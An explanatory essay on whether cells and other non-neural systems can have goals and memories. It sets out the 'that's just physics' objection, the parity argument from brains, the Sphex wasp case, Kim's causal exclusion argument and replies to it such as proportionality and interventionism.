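# Can Physical Mechanisms Have Goals and Memories? The "That's Just Physics" Objection in Biology

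## What the dispute is about

Biologists often describe cells, tissues and brainless organisms in words that most people reserve for creatures with minds. They say that bacteria seek nutrients, immune cells hunt, and a wounded tissue remembers its shape. A common objection is that these processes are just physics and chemistry, so the words are at best figures of speech. Philosophers have long argued over whether that objection works, and since about 2020 biologists have taken up the argument again, somewhat heatedly.

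The stock example is a film that David Rogers of Vanderbilt University made in the 1950s of a smear of human blood and bacteria under a microscope. A neutrophil, a white blood cell that serves as the body's first defence against infection, crawls among the red blood cells behind a bacterium. The bacterium zigzags, and the neutrophil turns after it and eventually engulfs it. UCSF (2017), the medical university in San Francisco, calls the film a classic familiar to most cell biologists.

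Suppose two people watch a neutrophil follow a bacterium. One says that the cell is chasing the bacterium. The other says that it is only chemistry, and can back this up in detail. Molecules spread out from around the bacterium, and receptors on the neutrophil's surface bind them. *Phosphoinositide Signaling in Immune Cell Migration* explains how the receptors then switch on enzymes that make a particular lipid in the membrane at the cell's front, while another enzyme breaks down the same lipid at the rear. The lipid draws in proteins that make actin filaments grow at the front, and the growing filaments push the cell forward. So the cell moves towards higher concentrations of the molecules, even when the gradient is very shallow.

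In *Neutrophil Chasing Bacteria*, a short set of notes on the film, Stossel (1999) described the neutrophil's movement both as a response to chemicals and as a pursuit. He put "chasing" in quotation marks and named two likely attractants, a fragment of an immune protein and a class of bacterial peptides. A few sentences later, he wrote that the neutrophil "relentlessly pursues the microbe", this time without putting the verb in quotation marks.

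The two observers can agree about every event in the film. They disagree about whether a complete chemical account would make the word "chasing" false. Watching more closely will not do much to settle this. Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, thought it nearly impossible to see the film without imagining a predator and its prey. That is a fact about viewers, and people also see chases in cartoons of moving triangles.

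### Goals, memory, knowledge and feeling

Part of the trouble is that "chasing" can carry several claims at once:

- The cell has a goal. At a minimum, it tends to reach a particular state from different starting points and despite disturbances.
- The cell remembers. Something that happened to it earlier left a change in it, and that change affects what it does now.
- The cell knows something, for instance where the bacterium is.
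- The cell feels something, such as hunger or excitement. The usual word for this capacity is sentience.

Authors disagree about what else each of these requires, especially the first three. But evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

Neutrophils respond to many attractants, which sometimes pull them in opposite directions. According to *The Regulation of Neutrophil Migration in Patients with Sepsis*, bacterial peptides and immune-protein fragments then override the intermediate signals that help to recruit neutrophils in the first place. One would expect this of a cell with the goal of reaching infections, but also of two signalling pathways, one of which suppresses the other. The observers disagree about whether these are competing descriptions or two descriptions of the same thing.

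The verbs in research papers do not settle whether cells have goals. In the experiment reported in *Leading edge competition promotes context-dependent responses to receptor inputs*, researchers sent HL60 cells, a line used in laboratories as a model for neutrophils, down channels six micrometres wide with a symmetrical fork every fifty micrometres. At each fork, a cell pushed one front into each branch, and the two fronts competed until one retracted. The cells went left and right equally often. The paper says that the cells "choose directions randomly", but "choose" here means only that one front retracted.

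Memory has better experimental support. *Cells use molecular working memory to navigate in changing chemoattractant fields* describes an experiment in which researchers exposed human breast cells to a growth factor gradient for five hours, gradually making it shallower, and then washed it out. The cells kept moving towards the vanished source for a while, then wandered like unstimulated cells. A uniform dose of the growth factor produced no directed movement, so the cells seem to have retained information about direction. *Short- and long-term memory of moving amoeboid cells* attributes the persistent crawling of the amoeba *Dictyostelium* to short- and long-term directional memory. It reports the same pattern of movement in human neutrophils, which may have a similar memory.

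The wash-out experiment also shows why remembering should be distinguished from knowing. After the wash, the cells were heading for a source that no longer existed. Whatever information they retained about its position was out of date, so it was not knowledge in the ordinary sense. Some distinguished biologists have nevertheless spoken of cells as having knowledge. Barbara McClintock, in the Nobel lecture that Ball quotes, hoped that biology would determine "the extent of knowledge the cell has of itself".

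Rogers's film doesn't show whether the neutrophil feels anything, and one can hold that it has a goal while denying that it has any experience. But not everyone thinks talk of goals can be separated so easily from talk of experience. James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute, told Quanta Magazine (*Is Life Just Different?*, 2026) that "agency", the capacity to act towards one's own goals, gets its meaning from the way people talk about each other's intentions, beliefs and deliberations. On this view, someone who applies the word to a cell risks implying, without saying so, that the cell is self-aware.

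### The vocabulary

Here, a mechanism is a set of physical parts whose organised interactions produce a behaviour. The organisation matters as much as the parts. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, compare an organism with a soup of the same lipids, proteins and nucleotides, which can't maintain itself or reproduce as the organism can. Calling something a mechanism in this sense leaves open whether it has a goal, which is the question in dispute.

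A non-neural system is any system without neurons, living or artificial, such as a bacterium, a plant, a patch of skin or a thermostat. These examples are so varied that there is reason to doubt the category is a natural kind. A level of description is the degree of detail at which someone describes a system. Someone could describe the same few seconds of Rogers's film at three levels, as lipids and actin filaments, as a crawling cell, or as a body fighting off an infection.

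Teleology comes from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal, and *logos*, an account. In *Teleonomy*, Dresow and Love (2023) distinguish two uses of the word. It can mean a form of explanation, in which something exists or happens because of the end it serves. It can also mean the thing that needs explaining, usually behaviour that looks goal-directed. Someone may accept that neutrophils show teleology in the second sense and still reject it as a form of explanation.

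Biologists introduced the newer word "teleonomy" for apparent goal-directedness in organisms, to avoid any suggestion of foresight or design. Bourrat and Barron report a common usage in which a teleological system actually has a goal, while a teleonomic one only behaves as if it had one. The original definition did not make this distinction.

### From Aristotle to vitalism

Greek philosophy had two accounts of purpose in nature. In Plato's *Timaeus*, a divine craftsman imposes order on the world from outside. Aristotle explained purpose without a craftsman. As Dresow and Love explain, he held that each kind of animal has the parts it has because of needs that follow from its way of life. He also separated goals from conscious planning, more than two thousand years ago. In a line from the *Physics* that Ball quotes, he called it absurd to deny purpose merely "because we do not observe the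 agent deliberating".

The new physics of the seventeenth century stopped explaining things by the kind of purpose Aristotle had used. René Descartes described animals as machines and set out to explain their bodies only by matter in motion. Dresow and Love call it a myth that the new physics drove purpose out of science, though popular histories tend to tell the story that way. William Harvey went on using Aristotle's purposes in anatomy. Robert Boyle, a committed mechanist, thought that God had chosen the laws of motion to suit divine ends. Boyle located purpose in the organism's maker rather than in the organism, and a physicist could work out the motions without mentioning it.

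Living things remained hard to fit into this programme. Immanuel Kant predicted in 1790 that there would never be a "Newton for a blade of grass". Asma, in *Teleology Rises from the Grave*, takes Kant's reason to be that one can always ask what a part of a living thing is for, a question with no counterpart in physics.

One response was vitalism, the view that physics and chemistry cannot wholly account for living things. The eighteenth-century embryologist Caspar Friedrich Wolff thought the missing element was an organising force, which he called the *vis essentialis*. Hans Driesch, working around 1900, called his version *entelechy* and used it to explain why embryos develop as though towards a goal. Henri Bergson extended the idea to evolution as a whole with his *élan vital*.

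The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr gave the standard criticism of vitalism in his essay *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961). He complained that the vitalists had only replaced an unknown x with an unknown y or z, since naming an unknown factor explains nothing, though he allowed that some of their observations were correct. By the 1950s professional biology had almost no avowed vitalists left, but vitalism had made any talk of purpose suspect, and biologists who wanted to discuss goals had to show that they were not reintroducing the vital force.

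### Darwin, Pittendrigh, Mayr and Monod

Charles Darwin had removed the need for a designer. If organisms vary and pass on some variations that help them survive and reproduce, natural selection can produce the appearance of design on its own. Even the people involved were unsure whether this abolished teleology or rescued it. The botanist Asa Gray wrote in 1874 that Darwin had done science a service by bringing teleology back to it, and Darwin replied that the remark especially pleased him.

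Colin Pittendrigh coined "teleonomic" in 1958, in a chapter on adaptation. He wanted biologists to be able to describe a system as directed towards an end without implying that the end brings about the behaviour. On Dresow and Love's reading, he was unfair to Aristotle, who never claimed that ends are productive causes. The term applied to organisms and their parts but not to evolution, which on Pittendrigh's account has no goal.

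Mayr argued that a bird starting its migration acts purposefully because natural selection has given it a programme, written in its DNA, that leads it to do so. In his view, a suitably programmed computer is purposive in the same way. He called this "purely mechanistic purposiveness". It is a fairly direct answer to the second observer of Rogers's film, since Mayr held that a mechanism can act with a purpose.

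Mayr also showed that one "why" question can have several true answers. A warbler left Mayr's summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August, and he gave four causes that he considered equally legitimate: the bird would starve there in winter, it had inherited a disposition to migrate, the days had shortened, and a cold air mass had just arrived.

Mayr conceded that genetic programmes are partly open, leaving room for learning, memory and regeneration. Ball objects that saying organisms have a programme, in this broad sense, is little more than saying they have goals and some means of reaching them.

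In *Chance and Necessity* (1971), the molecular biologist Jacques Monod held that science assumes there is no plan or intention in the universe. He also wrote that all living beings are "objects endowed with a purpose or project", a property he called "teleonomy", and he recognised that the two statements seemed to contradict each other. Someone who says only "it's just physics" accepts the first statement but hasn't yet addressed the second.

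The term "teleonomy" became less common after the 1970s. Its users had broadened it in different ways, and philosophers had found a respectable account of teleological explanation that didn't need it. In Larry Wright's schema, X exists because it does Z. Fish have swim bladders because swim bladders kept earlier fish buoyant, and those fish left descendants. Every cause comes before its effect, but the explanation still appeals to what the organ is for. The schema helps explain how organs can have purposes, but it does less to show that a neutrophil has goals, because a heart is for pumping blood in the same sense and few people think a heart is trying to do anything.

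### The return of agency

The current round of the dispute began with *Cognition all the way down* (Levin and Dennett, 2020), an essay in the magazine *Aeon* by Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It urged biologists to treat cells and tissues as "agents with agendas (even if unthinking ones)". Levin and Dennett argued that engineers had worked with goal-directed machines since the cybernetics of the 1940s without any mysticism, and that biologists could do the same. They agreed that one can credit things with too many goals, but they thought excessive caution about purpose, which they called teleophobia, was holding biology back. They also proposed a continuum in place of the idea that humans have real goals while everything else has only "as if" ones. Their position was not vitalism, since the essay describes people, too, as physical mechanisms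 made of physical mechanisms.

Others reached similar conclusions by studying evolution and development. In 2022 the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh defined biological agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence by regulating its structures and activities as conditions change. Sultan told Quanta Magazine that this involves neither conscious desire nor anything "spooky". The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell and the philosopher Álvaro Moreno also argue that agency is a real feature of organisms. In *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, Levin and Watson (2025) place the dispute within a recurring debate between mechanists and organicists. Organicists take the organised whole seriously without adding a vital force.

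The critics mostly accept that organisms are goal-directed in some sense. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology at Bristol, suspects that "agency" is often a fancy synonym for flexible behaviour, which biologists have always known about. Bourrat and Barron find goal language useful in some contexts but warn against "teleophilia", the habit of finding goals everywhere. DiFrisco is the least sympathetic. In 2025 he and Richard Gawne called biological agency "a concept without a research program". He says that natural selection explains why organisms behave in goal-directed ways, and that the further claim that they devise their own goals is untestable unless they can report their mental states. When a biologist says an organism decided something, DiFrisco takes this as shorthand for the mechanism that produced the behaviour.

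## The objection and the argument from brains

DiFrisco's worry is about what the word "agency" means. Levin reports a blunter objection in Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions*. When researchers work out how some simple organism stores information or settles on a direction, people respond, "ah, I see how that works, so then that's just physics", and conclude that the organism never had a real memory or made a real decision. This is Levin's account of his opponents, so the wording may be unfair to some of them, but the second observer of Rogers's film says much the same thing.

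Applied to the neutrophil, the objection runs:

1. Physics and chemistry fully explain what the neutrophil does.
2. If physics and chemistry fully explain what something does, it has no goals and no memories.
3. So the neutrophil has no goals and no memories.

People usually state the first line and the last and leave out the middle one, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Discovering the pathway behind a cell's apparent memory is supposed to show that the cell never had a memory, and it can show that only if having a full physical mechanism rules memory out.

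Levin accepts the first line, so the dispute is about the hidden premise. In *Mind Everywhere* (2026), a defence of Levin's approach, Levin and David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health treat it as guaranteed that some physical mechanism underlies any goal-directed activity, whether in humans, tissues or ant colonies.

### Brains are physical too

The reply, known as the parity argument, is that human brains are physical mechanisms, and humans have goals and memories. So having a physical mechanism doesn't rule out goals or memories, and the hidden premise is false. The premise covers everything that physics and chemistry explain, so one counterexample refutes it.

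Levin and Resnik write that all cognitive systems, including us, "exhibit chemistry, not magic" at the lower levels. They add that someone could describe every act of a person's life particle by particle. The description would contain no intentions, but few people would conclude that the person never intended anything.

When neuroscientists trace a memory to altered connections between neurons, they conclude that they have found how the brain stores it, not that the animal has no memory. Someone who argues that a cell has no memory because physical mechanisms explain its behavior needs a reason for treating the two cases differently.

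A dualist, who believes the human mind is not wholly physical, can keep the hidden premise because on that view humans are not a counterexample to it. But this position is awkward for a biologist who objected to goals because they sounded unscientific.

A critic could replace the hidden premise with a more careful one. It might be that a complete physical account leaves nothing for goals to explain, or that mental words apply only to whole persons. These are different objections, and the parity argument doesn't answer them. A third possibility is that a cell's chemistry, unlike a brain's, is too simple. But this gives up the original objection by making complexity the test, and the critic must then explain how much complexity is enough and why. Levin and Resnik don't think complexity is the right test either, because they think a process can be complex and unpredictable without being at all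 intelligent.

### What the argument leaves open

The parity argument shows that being physical does not rule out having goals. It does not show that any particular cell has a goal, because things without goals, such as puddles, are physical too. Levin and Resnik accept this, writing that mental terms can be "neither ruled out nor claimed in any particular case without experimental support".

They also say that to have any intelligence, a system must keep working towards a goal despite difficulties and be able to reach it from different starting points. They think a thermostat meets this standard but a chunk of granite does not. On the Levin Lab page, however, Levin credits even a bowling ball with a minimal "nano-goal", reasoning that a roller coaster designer has to get things up the hill but can leave them to come down by themselves. These views seem hard to reconcile, since a granite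 ball rolls downhill as reliably as any other. The parity argument doesn't resolve this, because the thermostat and the ball are equally physical.

Levin tries to close some of the gap in *Nothing in biology makes sense without teleology*, a talk at Caltech. He starts with humans, who uncontroversially have goals, and points out that the electrical machinery behind human goal-seeking is ancient and widespread. Levin and Resnik list ion channels, electrical synapses and neurotransmitters, and say that bacterial colonies already use components like these for brain-like signalling.

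Shared parts make goals outside brains less surprising, but they are fairly weak evidence that any given tissue has goals. The same parts can do very different jobs, as transistors do in a hearing aid and a chess computer. Levin doesn't rest his case on shared parts alone. In the same talk, he says that nobody can study goals by observation only, and that one has to put a barrier between the system and its supposed goal and see whether the system gets round it. This perturbation test works best when the system has never met the barrier before.

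### Denying goals to brains as well

The parity argument requires treating brains and cells alike, which could mean attributing goals to both or to neither. An eliminativist agrees that both are physical mechanisms and concludes that neither has goals.

The physiologist Jacques Loeb came close to this in *The Mechanistic Conception of Life* (1912), where he called human beings "only chemical mechanisms" and hoped physics and chemistry would eventually explain their inner lives. He proposed replacing the "metaphysical term 'will'" with "photochemical action of light" when describing animals that fly or creep towards light. He thought human wishes and hopes came from instincts comparable to the one that sends an insect to a lamp.

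The parity argument can't refute a thoroughgoing eliminativist, because it assumes that humans have goals. Levin defends this assumption by saying that "if goals mean anything at all, we as humans are an example". This is plausible, but people can be wrong about what seem to be their best examples, as they were when they thought whales were fish. Some philosophers say that eliminativists refute themselves, since people argue for a view on purpose. The eliminativist can answer that this description of arguing assumes the point in dispute.

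A better answer is that eliminativism can't support the original objection. "That's not real memory" contrasts the cell with something that does have real memory. If nothing does, the remark applies to everything, not just cells.

The eliminativist will also have to restore some of the old distinctions. Loeb himself noted that people speak of an act of will when a live sparrow flies down to a seed, but not when a dead one falls on it. He attributed the difference to chemical reactions in the live bird's sense organs, nerves and muscles. That may be right, but the difference remains. Likewise, someone who walks round a hole in the road to reach a shop is doing something that someone who falls into the hole is not. Whatever we call this difference, we can ask which side of it a neutrophil is on.

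Loeb didn't apply his policy evenly, either. He wrote that a mother loves her children because she has inherited the instinct to care for them, and that people struggle for justice because instinct compels them to. These explanations take for granted that love and the struggle for justice exist. Yet Loeb explained away the will of plant lice, and it isn't obvious what justified the difference.

### From egg to adult

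Levin's other argument begins with the fact that every human was once a single cell. On the Levin Lab page he presents it as a dilemma. If single cells have goals, then little bags of chemicals have goals, but if they don't, then neither does a fertilised egg, and someone has to explain when goals appear during a long, gradual development. Evolution raises the same difficulty, with microbes in place of the egg. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, Levin calls such questions unsolvable for anyone looking for "a clean, bright line". He prefers to ask how much of a capacity a system has, and of what kind.

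Even if there is no line, it doesn't follow that the egg has a little of what the adult has. A quantity can stay at zero for a while and then rise without a jump. Nobody can name the minute when a child begins to speak English, but a newborn doesn't speak it at all.

The reasoning also works equally well in either direction. Levin starts with an adult who has goals, steps back through stages that each differ very little from the next, and concludes that the egg must have goals of some minimal sort. An opponent can start with a single protein, say that it obviously has no goals, and move forward in equally small steps to conclude that the adult has none. Philosophers call this kind of puzzle a sorites, after the Greek word for a heap, because removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. The two conclusions contradict each other, and the lack of a sharp line gives no reason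 to prefer Levin's.

Levin's use of the argument is also in tension with his insistence that experiments, not armchair reasoning, must decide how much cognition a system has. He says that even if biologists had no data on simple organisms, they could be sure that some microbe had a borderline capacity and that they had not yet looked in the right way. Gradual evolution does make it likely that borderline cases existed at some point, but it doesn't establish whether a particular cell alive today is one of them.

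The argument does work against people who hold that goals are all or nothing and appear with the nervous system. Nervous systems also develop gradually, so these people must either allow borderline cases or name a threshold and say why it matters. Levin can fairly ask them to do one or the other, but not to give an exact date. "Some time after the neurons start working together" would be an acceptable answer if there were a good reason for it.

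### When a mechanism does count against a goal

Sometimes people learn how a thing works and rightly stop saying that it had a goal. We can look for the reason in Loeb's experiments on tropisms, his name for movements that an outside stimulus forces on an organism.

Loeb let potted plants infested with plant lice dry out beside a closed window. The lice grew wings, left the plants and flew to the glass. He collected them in a test tube, and they crowded into the end nearer the light. When he turned the tube round, they went straight back to the light. He explained this by the symmetry of the animal's body. Light from one side speeds up chemical reactions in one eye more than in the other, so the muscles on the two sides pull unequally. The animal turns until both eyes receive the same amount of light, which leaves it facing the source.

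Loeb used the same explanation for the caterpillars of the moth *Porthesia chrysorrhoea*. They leave their winter nest hungry in spring and climb to the tips of branches, where the first buds are, as though searching for food. When Loeb put unfed caterpillars in a tube pointing at a window, with their favourite leaves close behind them, they crept to the window end and starved there. Outdoors they avoid starving because their attraction to light disappears once they have eaten, so they can crawl down again to find more leaves.

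The caterpillars' starvation is strong evidence that they were not looking for leaves. The photochemistry adds very little to this evidence, which would be just as strong if Loeb had known nothing about the chemistry of the eye. He in fact knew rather little, and he admitted that nobody had yet directly measured whether the law he relied on, which relates the chemical effect of light to its intensity and duration, held for these movements in animals.

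We can still say, more modestly, that the plant lice reached the light from either end of the tube. The chemical explanation makes that easier to understand without making it less true. But even this description has a limit. Loeb wrote that an animal placed at equal distances from two equal lights heads between them, whereas a human being would walk to one or the other. An animal trying to reach a light should not get stuck between two so easily.

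In other cases the mechanism itself undermines the claim that an animal has a particular goal. Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024), in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, filmed insects around lamps at night and tracked others in the laboratory with motion-capture markers on their backs. The insects mostly flew at right angles to the direction of the lamp, not towards it as most people would say moths do. They also kept tilting their backs towards the lamp. Under an open sky this reflex keeps an insect the right way up, since the sky is normally the brightest thing in view. Beside a lamp it tips the insect over and steers it round in circles.

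If this is correct, moths should fly normally when the light comes from all over the space above them. Fabian and colleagues shone an ultraviolet bulb up at a white sheet stretched overhead, and the insects flew along underneath without gathering at the bulb. A simulated insect that only tilted its back to the light also reproduced the erratic paths seen around lamps. So the moth was probably not trying to reach the lamp, since this mechanism produces the circling without any tendency to approach. If anything, the mechanism supports the claim that the moth was keeping its back to the brightest part of its surroundings. It also doesn't show that Loeb was wrong about his plant lice, which had little room to fly in a test tube.

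In both cases, we reject the supposed goal because the animal keeps behaving the same way after the behaviour stops serving it. A mechanism is relevant when it predicts this persistence, not merely because it exists, since there would be a mechanism even if the animal did have the goal.

### The digger wasp

The most famous example of this kind is the wasp *Sphex*. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces how it became famous. The version philosophers know comes from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. A female wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to the edge of her burrow, leaves it there while she inspects the burrow, and then comes out and pulls it inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again. Wooldridge wrote that on one occasion she did this forty times.

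The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routines. Dennett, who later wrote *Cognition all the way down* with Levin, cited the wasp for about thirty years. The story seems to show that an animal that appears thoughtful is acting mechanically.

The story isn't very reliable. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre published the original experiment in 1879, and he did report forty repetitions by one wasp. But when he tried a second colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. Wasps in a third place repeated the routine again. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested another species, and their wasp stopped making the extra inspection after four moves on two of the days and after seven on another. Wooldridge's probable source described the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph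 as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left it out.

The most systematic test that Keijzer found is Jane Brockmann's, published in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as 15 positions around the burrow, in random order:

| What the wasp did | Number of wasps |
|---|---|
| Repeated the inspection all 15 times | 12 |
| Broke the routine and pulled the prey in | 10 |
| Gave up searching for the prey | 5 |
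| Did not finish for other reasons | 4 |

So only some wasps get stuck in the endless loop. This is awkward for the popular story, but it helps test whether rigidity or mechanism counts against a goal. The ten wasps that broke the routine were as much physical mechanisms as the twelve that didn't, so being a mechanism can't explain the difference. Fabre and Wooldridge both reasoned from the rigid behavior. Fabre saw a wasp repeat herself and inferred, without having looked inside a wasp's brain, that instinct compelled her. Wooldridge, who probably knew of the repetition only from a later summary, inferred something like a computer program.

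Fabre, who rejected evolution, took the wasp's repetition to show that insects lack the kind of mind that humans have. Wooldridge and Dennett drew the opposite moral, that if a complicated mechanism could account for the wasp, another could account for people. As Keijzer points out, both dualists and materialists used the same anecdote. Knowing that the wasp is a mechanism evidently doesn't settle what to conclude about its mind.

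Rigidity is better evidence, but mainly against the idea that the wasp understands what the inspection is for. It is much weaker evidence against her having the goal of getting prey to the burrow. Even the most repetitive wasps found the prey at distances of up to eight centimetres, in any of four directions, and brought it back to the same spot. Their behaviour became inflexible only once the prey was at the entrance.

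Repeating a step can also be sensible. The zoologist Walter Teschner noticed in the 1950s that some digger wasps use the trip inside to turn round, so skipping it means learning a new manoeuvre. Brockmann thought the repeated entries were almost certainly adaptive, because prey easily gets stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. An experimenter who sees a pointless inspection may have misunderstood what the wasp is doing.

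Breaking a routine is not always evidence of a goal either, since a tired wasp will also stop repeating herself. The five wasps that gave up searching escaped the loop, as did the ten that pulled their prey inside, but the five had done nothing to feed their larvae.

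## If physics explains everything, what do goals explain?

The parity argument shows that something can be wholly physical and still have goals, but not that the goals do anything. Suppose a neutrophil has the goal of reaching a bacterium. Its receptors, lipids and actin filaments are enough to turn it left, so what does the goal contribute? The same question arises for a person who walks to the kitchen for a glass of water, since nerve signals and muscle contractions seem to be enough to move the legs.

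The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into the exclusion argument, which he defended in several versions from the late 1980s onwards. He was writing about minds, but one can make the same argument about a cell's goals or memories.

### Kim's exclusion argument

For the neutrophil's left turn, the argument goes like this:

1. Distinctness: the cell's goal is not the same thing as any physical state.
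2. Dependence: the goal still depends on the physical facts, so it could not have been different unless something physical had been different too.
3. Closure: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The turn is a physical event, and the chemistry at the cell's membrane is sufficient for it.
4. Exclusion: an event has only one sufficient cause at a time, except in cases of overdetermination, as when two gunmen fire fatal shots at the same moment.
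5. The neutrophil's turn is not a case of overdetermination.
6. So the goal did not cause the turn.

Kim did not always state closure this way. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda quotes him as writing that "no physical event has a cause outside the physical domain". If that means non-physical causes are impossible, closure alone rules out the goal as a cause, and the exclusion premise is redundant. Kim later made clear that he meant something weaker, so the argument depends on the exclusion premise.

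Exclusion seems obvious in the case of gunmen, but gunmen act independently of each other. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* identifies "complete independent cause" as one of the two central concepts in Kim's argument. A goal that depends on the chemistry is not independent of it, so it is less clear that the two compete. Kim's side can reply that a goal which depends entirely on the chemistry has no influence of its own. *Kim on Causal Exclusion 2* is sceptical of the exclusion argument for a related reason, and suggests that it seems self-evident mainly when it is not examined closely.

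Kim's target was the popular view that mental states are real causes and depend on physical states without being identical to them. He thought its defenders had to give up part of it, and where possible he preferred to drop the claim that the two are distinct rather than conclude that minds do nothing. If the neutrophil's goal is identical to an organised physical state of the cell, then the goal causes the turn because that state does. Kim's argument shows at most that the goal is either physical or causes nothing, so it doesn't support the claim that the cell has no goal because it is only chemistry.

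Kim's argument would also seem to rule out chemical explanations. A receptor is an arrangement of electrons and nuclei, so if lower-level causes always exclude higher-level ones, the receptor did not turn the cell either. Kim denied that his argument spreads this far. Campbell, in *Does Same-Level Causation Entail Downward Causation?*, also denies it, but he does so by rejecting an intuition the argument relies on, that there is a tension between saying that an underlying state fixes a property now and saying that an earlier property at the same level caused it.

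### Is physics closed?

Another response is to deny closure. Ellis (2020) does roughly this in *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain*, which includes his exchange on the subject with fellow physicist Carlo Rovelli. Both agree that smoking causes cancer. Rovelli adds that "smoking" refers to an enormous collection of particle arrangements, many of which evolve into arrangements we call a person with cancer.

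Rovelli asks us to imagine chess players on two planets where everything looks the same, except that on one the rules let a player castle after moving the king. The games differ as a result, but the players must also remember different rules, so their synapses differ, and so does the physics. Rovelli argues that a high-level difference always comes with a microphysical one, and that there is nothing "in addition" to the microphysics.

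Ellis replies that a brain is an open system. New information keeps arriving and learning keeps changing the connections between neurons, so the brain's physical state this morning does not determine what it does tonight. That is true, but Rovelli had already included the surroundings in the relevant physical state. Ellis also argues that large-scale conditions change the constraints on how particles move, while agreeing that the underlying laws stay the same. This doesn't seem to refute closure, since the constraints are physical too.

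### Multiple realisability

In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that an octopus can presumably feel pain even though its nervous system is very different from ours. If so, pain can't be identical to one kind of human brain state. Philosophers say that pain is multiply realisable, meaning that different physical states can all be pain.

Jerry Fodor extended the point to the sciences in 1974. People pay each other with coins, cheques and strings of shells, which have nothing interesting in common physically. An economist can still state the law that bad money drives out good. A physicist could describe any single payment, but a physical version of the law would be an unmanageably long list of unrelated cases.

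This explains why biologists and economists don't just switch to physics. But it doesn't fully answer Kim, and it helps his argument in one way by supporting distinctness, which is one of his premises. A reductionist can also accept everything Fodor says about money in general and still insist that this particular payment was nothing more than this particular banknote changing hands.

### Proportionality

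Stephen Yablo's 1992 reply deals more directly with causes. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) describes his example of Sophie, a pigeon who has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Did she peck because it was red, or because it was scarlet?

Yablo argues that the pigeon pecked because the target was red. She would have pecked at a crimson target too, so "scarlet" includes a detail that made no difference. He calls the redness more proportional to the effect. Scarlet is a way of being red, and we don't normally think that one being a cause rules out the other. Yablo thought that mental states might be related to brain states in the same way.

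*Crimson brain, red mind* disputes that last step. Different shades of one colour exclude each other, since nothing can be both scarlet and crimson all over, but the physical states that realise a mental state don't have to. This damages Yablo's theory of what mental states are, but the advice to leave irrelevant detail out of a cause doesn't depend on that theory.

Proportionality doesn't always favour the higher level. If Sophie pecked at scarlet and ignored crimson, "scarlet" would be a better answer than "red". For the neutrophil, the exact position of each attractant molecule is surely too much detail, because many other arrangements with the same gradient would have turned the cell in the same direction. So the gradient is a better candidate for the cause of the turn than the positions, and it may also be a better one than the bacterium. If the cell would crawl just as readily towards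 a pipette leaking the same peptide, describing it as hunting bacteria adds a detail that made no difference to the turn.

### Causes as things one can change

On James Woodward's account of causation, X causes Y, roughly, if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention is a manipulation that doesn't affect Y except through X. Woodward (2011) uses this account in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* to argue that a property can be a cause even though it depends on physical properties and is not identical to them.

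Levin's biological example is the voltage that cells maintain across their outer membranes by moving charged atoms, or ions, through proteins, including pores called ion channels. His laboratory alters these voltages to change what a tissue builds, as in its regeneration experiments. Levin Lab reports that researchers can get the same anatomical effect with many different channels and types of ion, as long as the voltage is right. Levin calls the voltage a "coarse-grained master variable".

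If the report is right, the voltage is a good candidate for the cause in Woodward's sense, and it is more proportional to the anatomy than the identity of any channel is. The complementary test would be to open one of the same channels while holding the voltage steady. If the anatomy did not change, the case for the voltage would be stronger.

Knowing that the voltage matters also lets a researcher predict which other channels will change the anatomy. Someone who had found only that opening a certain potassium channel changes it would have little reason to try a chloride channel. Levin makes this point too, and says that a chemical story told after the experiment would not have suggested the next one.

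Voltage seems to count as a cause because changing it changes the anatomy, and this would be true even if nature had supplied only one kind of channel. Shapiro argues in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion* that interventionism is the right reply to Kim, but that Woodward and others were wrong to focus on multiple realisation. The variety of channels that can produce the voltage helps researchers find out which variable matters, but it doesn't seem to be what makes voltage a cause.

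A defender of Kim could object that we cannot attribute an experiment's result to a cell's voltage, because nobody can change the voltage without moving ions. A fair test of one variable usually holds the others fixed, which is impossible here. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, replies that this requirement should not apply to variables that depend on each other. Changing an upper-level variable also changes whatever realises it. If that disqualified the experiment, no upper-level variable could ever be a cause, and nobody could show that heating a room melts butter.

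Philosophers still disagree about whether this reply is principled or just convenient. Stern and Eva (2020), in *Antireductionist Interventionism*, discuss a challenge from Alexander Gebharter, who had argued that a formal theory of causation vindicates Kim. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, set out what they consider the strongest interventionist version of the exclusion argument and proposed a way to escape it in principle. Biologists can use Woodward's test before philosophers settle this, because the dispute is not about what will happen when they change the voltage.

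### Effective information

Proportionality requires the right amount of detail in an explanation but provides no way to measure that amount. Levin thinks information theory can help. When he denies that everything should eventually be explained at the lowest possible level, he cites *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi, 2013). Hoel and his colleagues built simple model systems and measured how strongly each system's present state determines its next one. In some of the models they found causal emergence, their term for cases where a coarser description scores higher than the complete one, even though the fine details determine everything in the coarser description.

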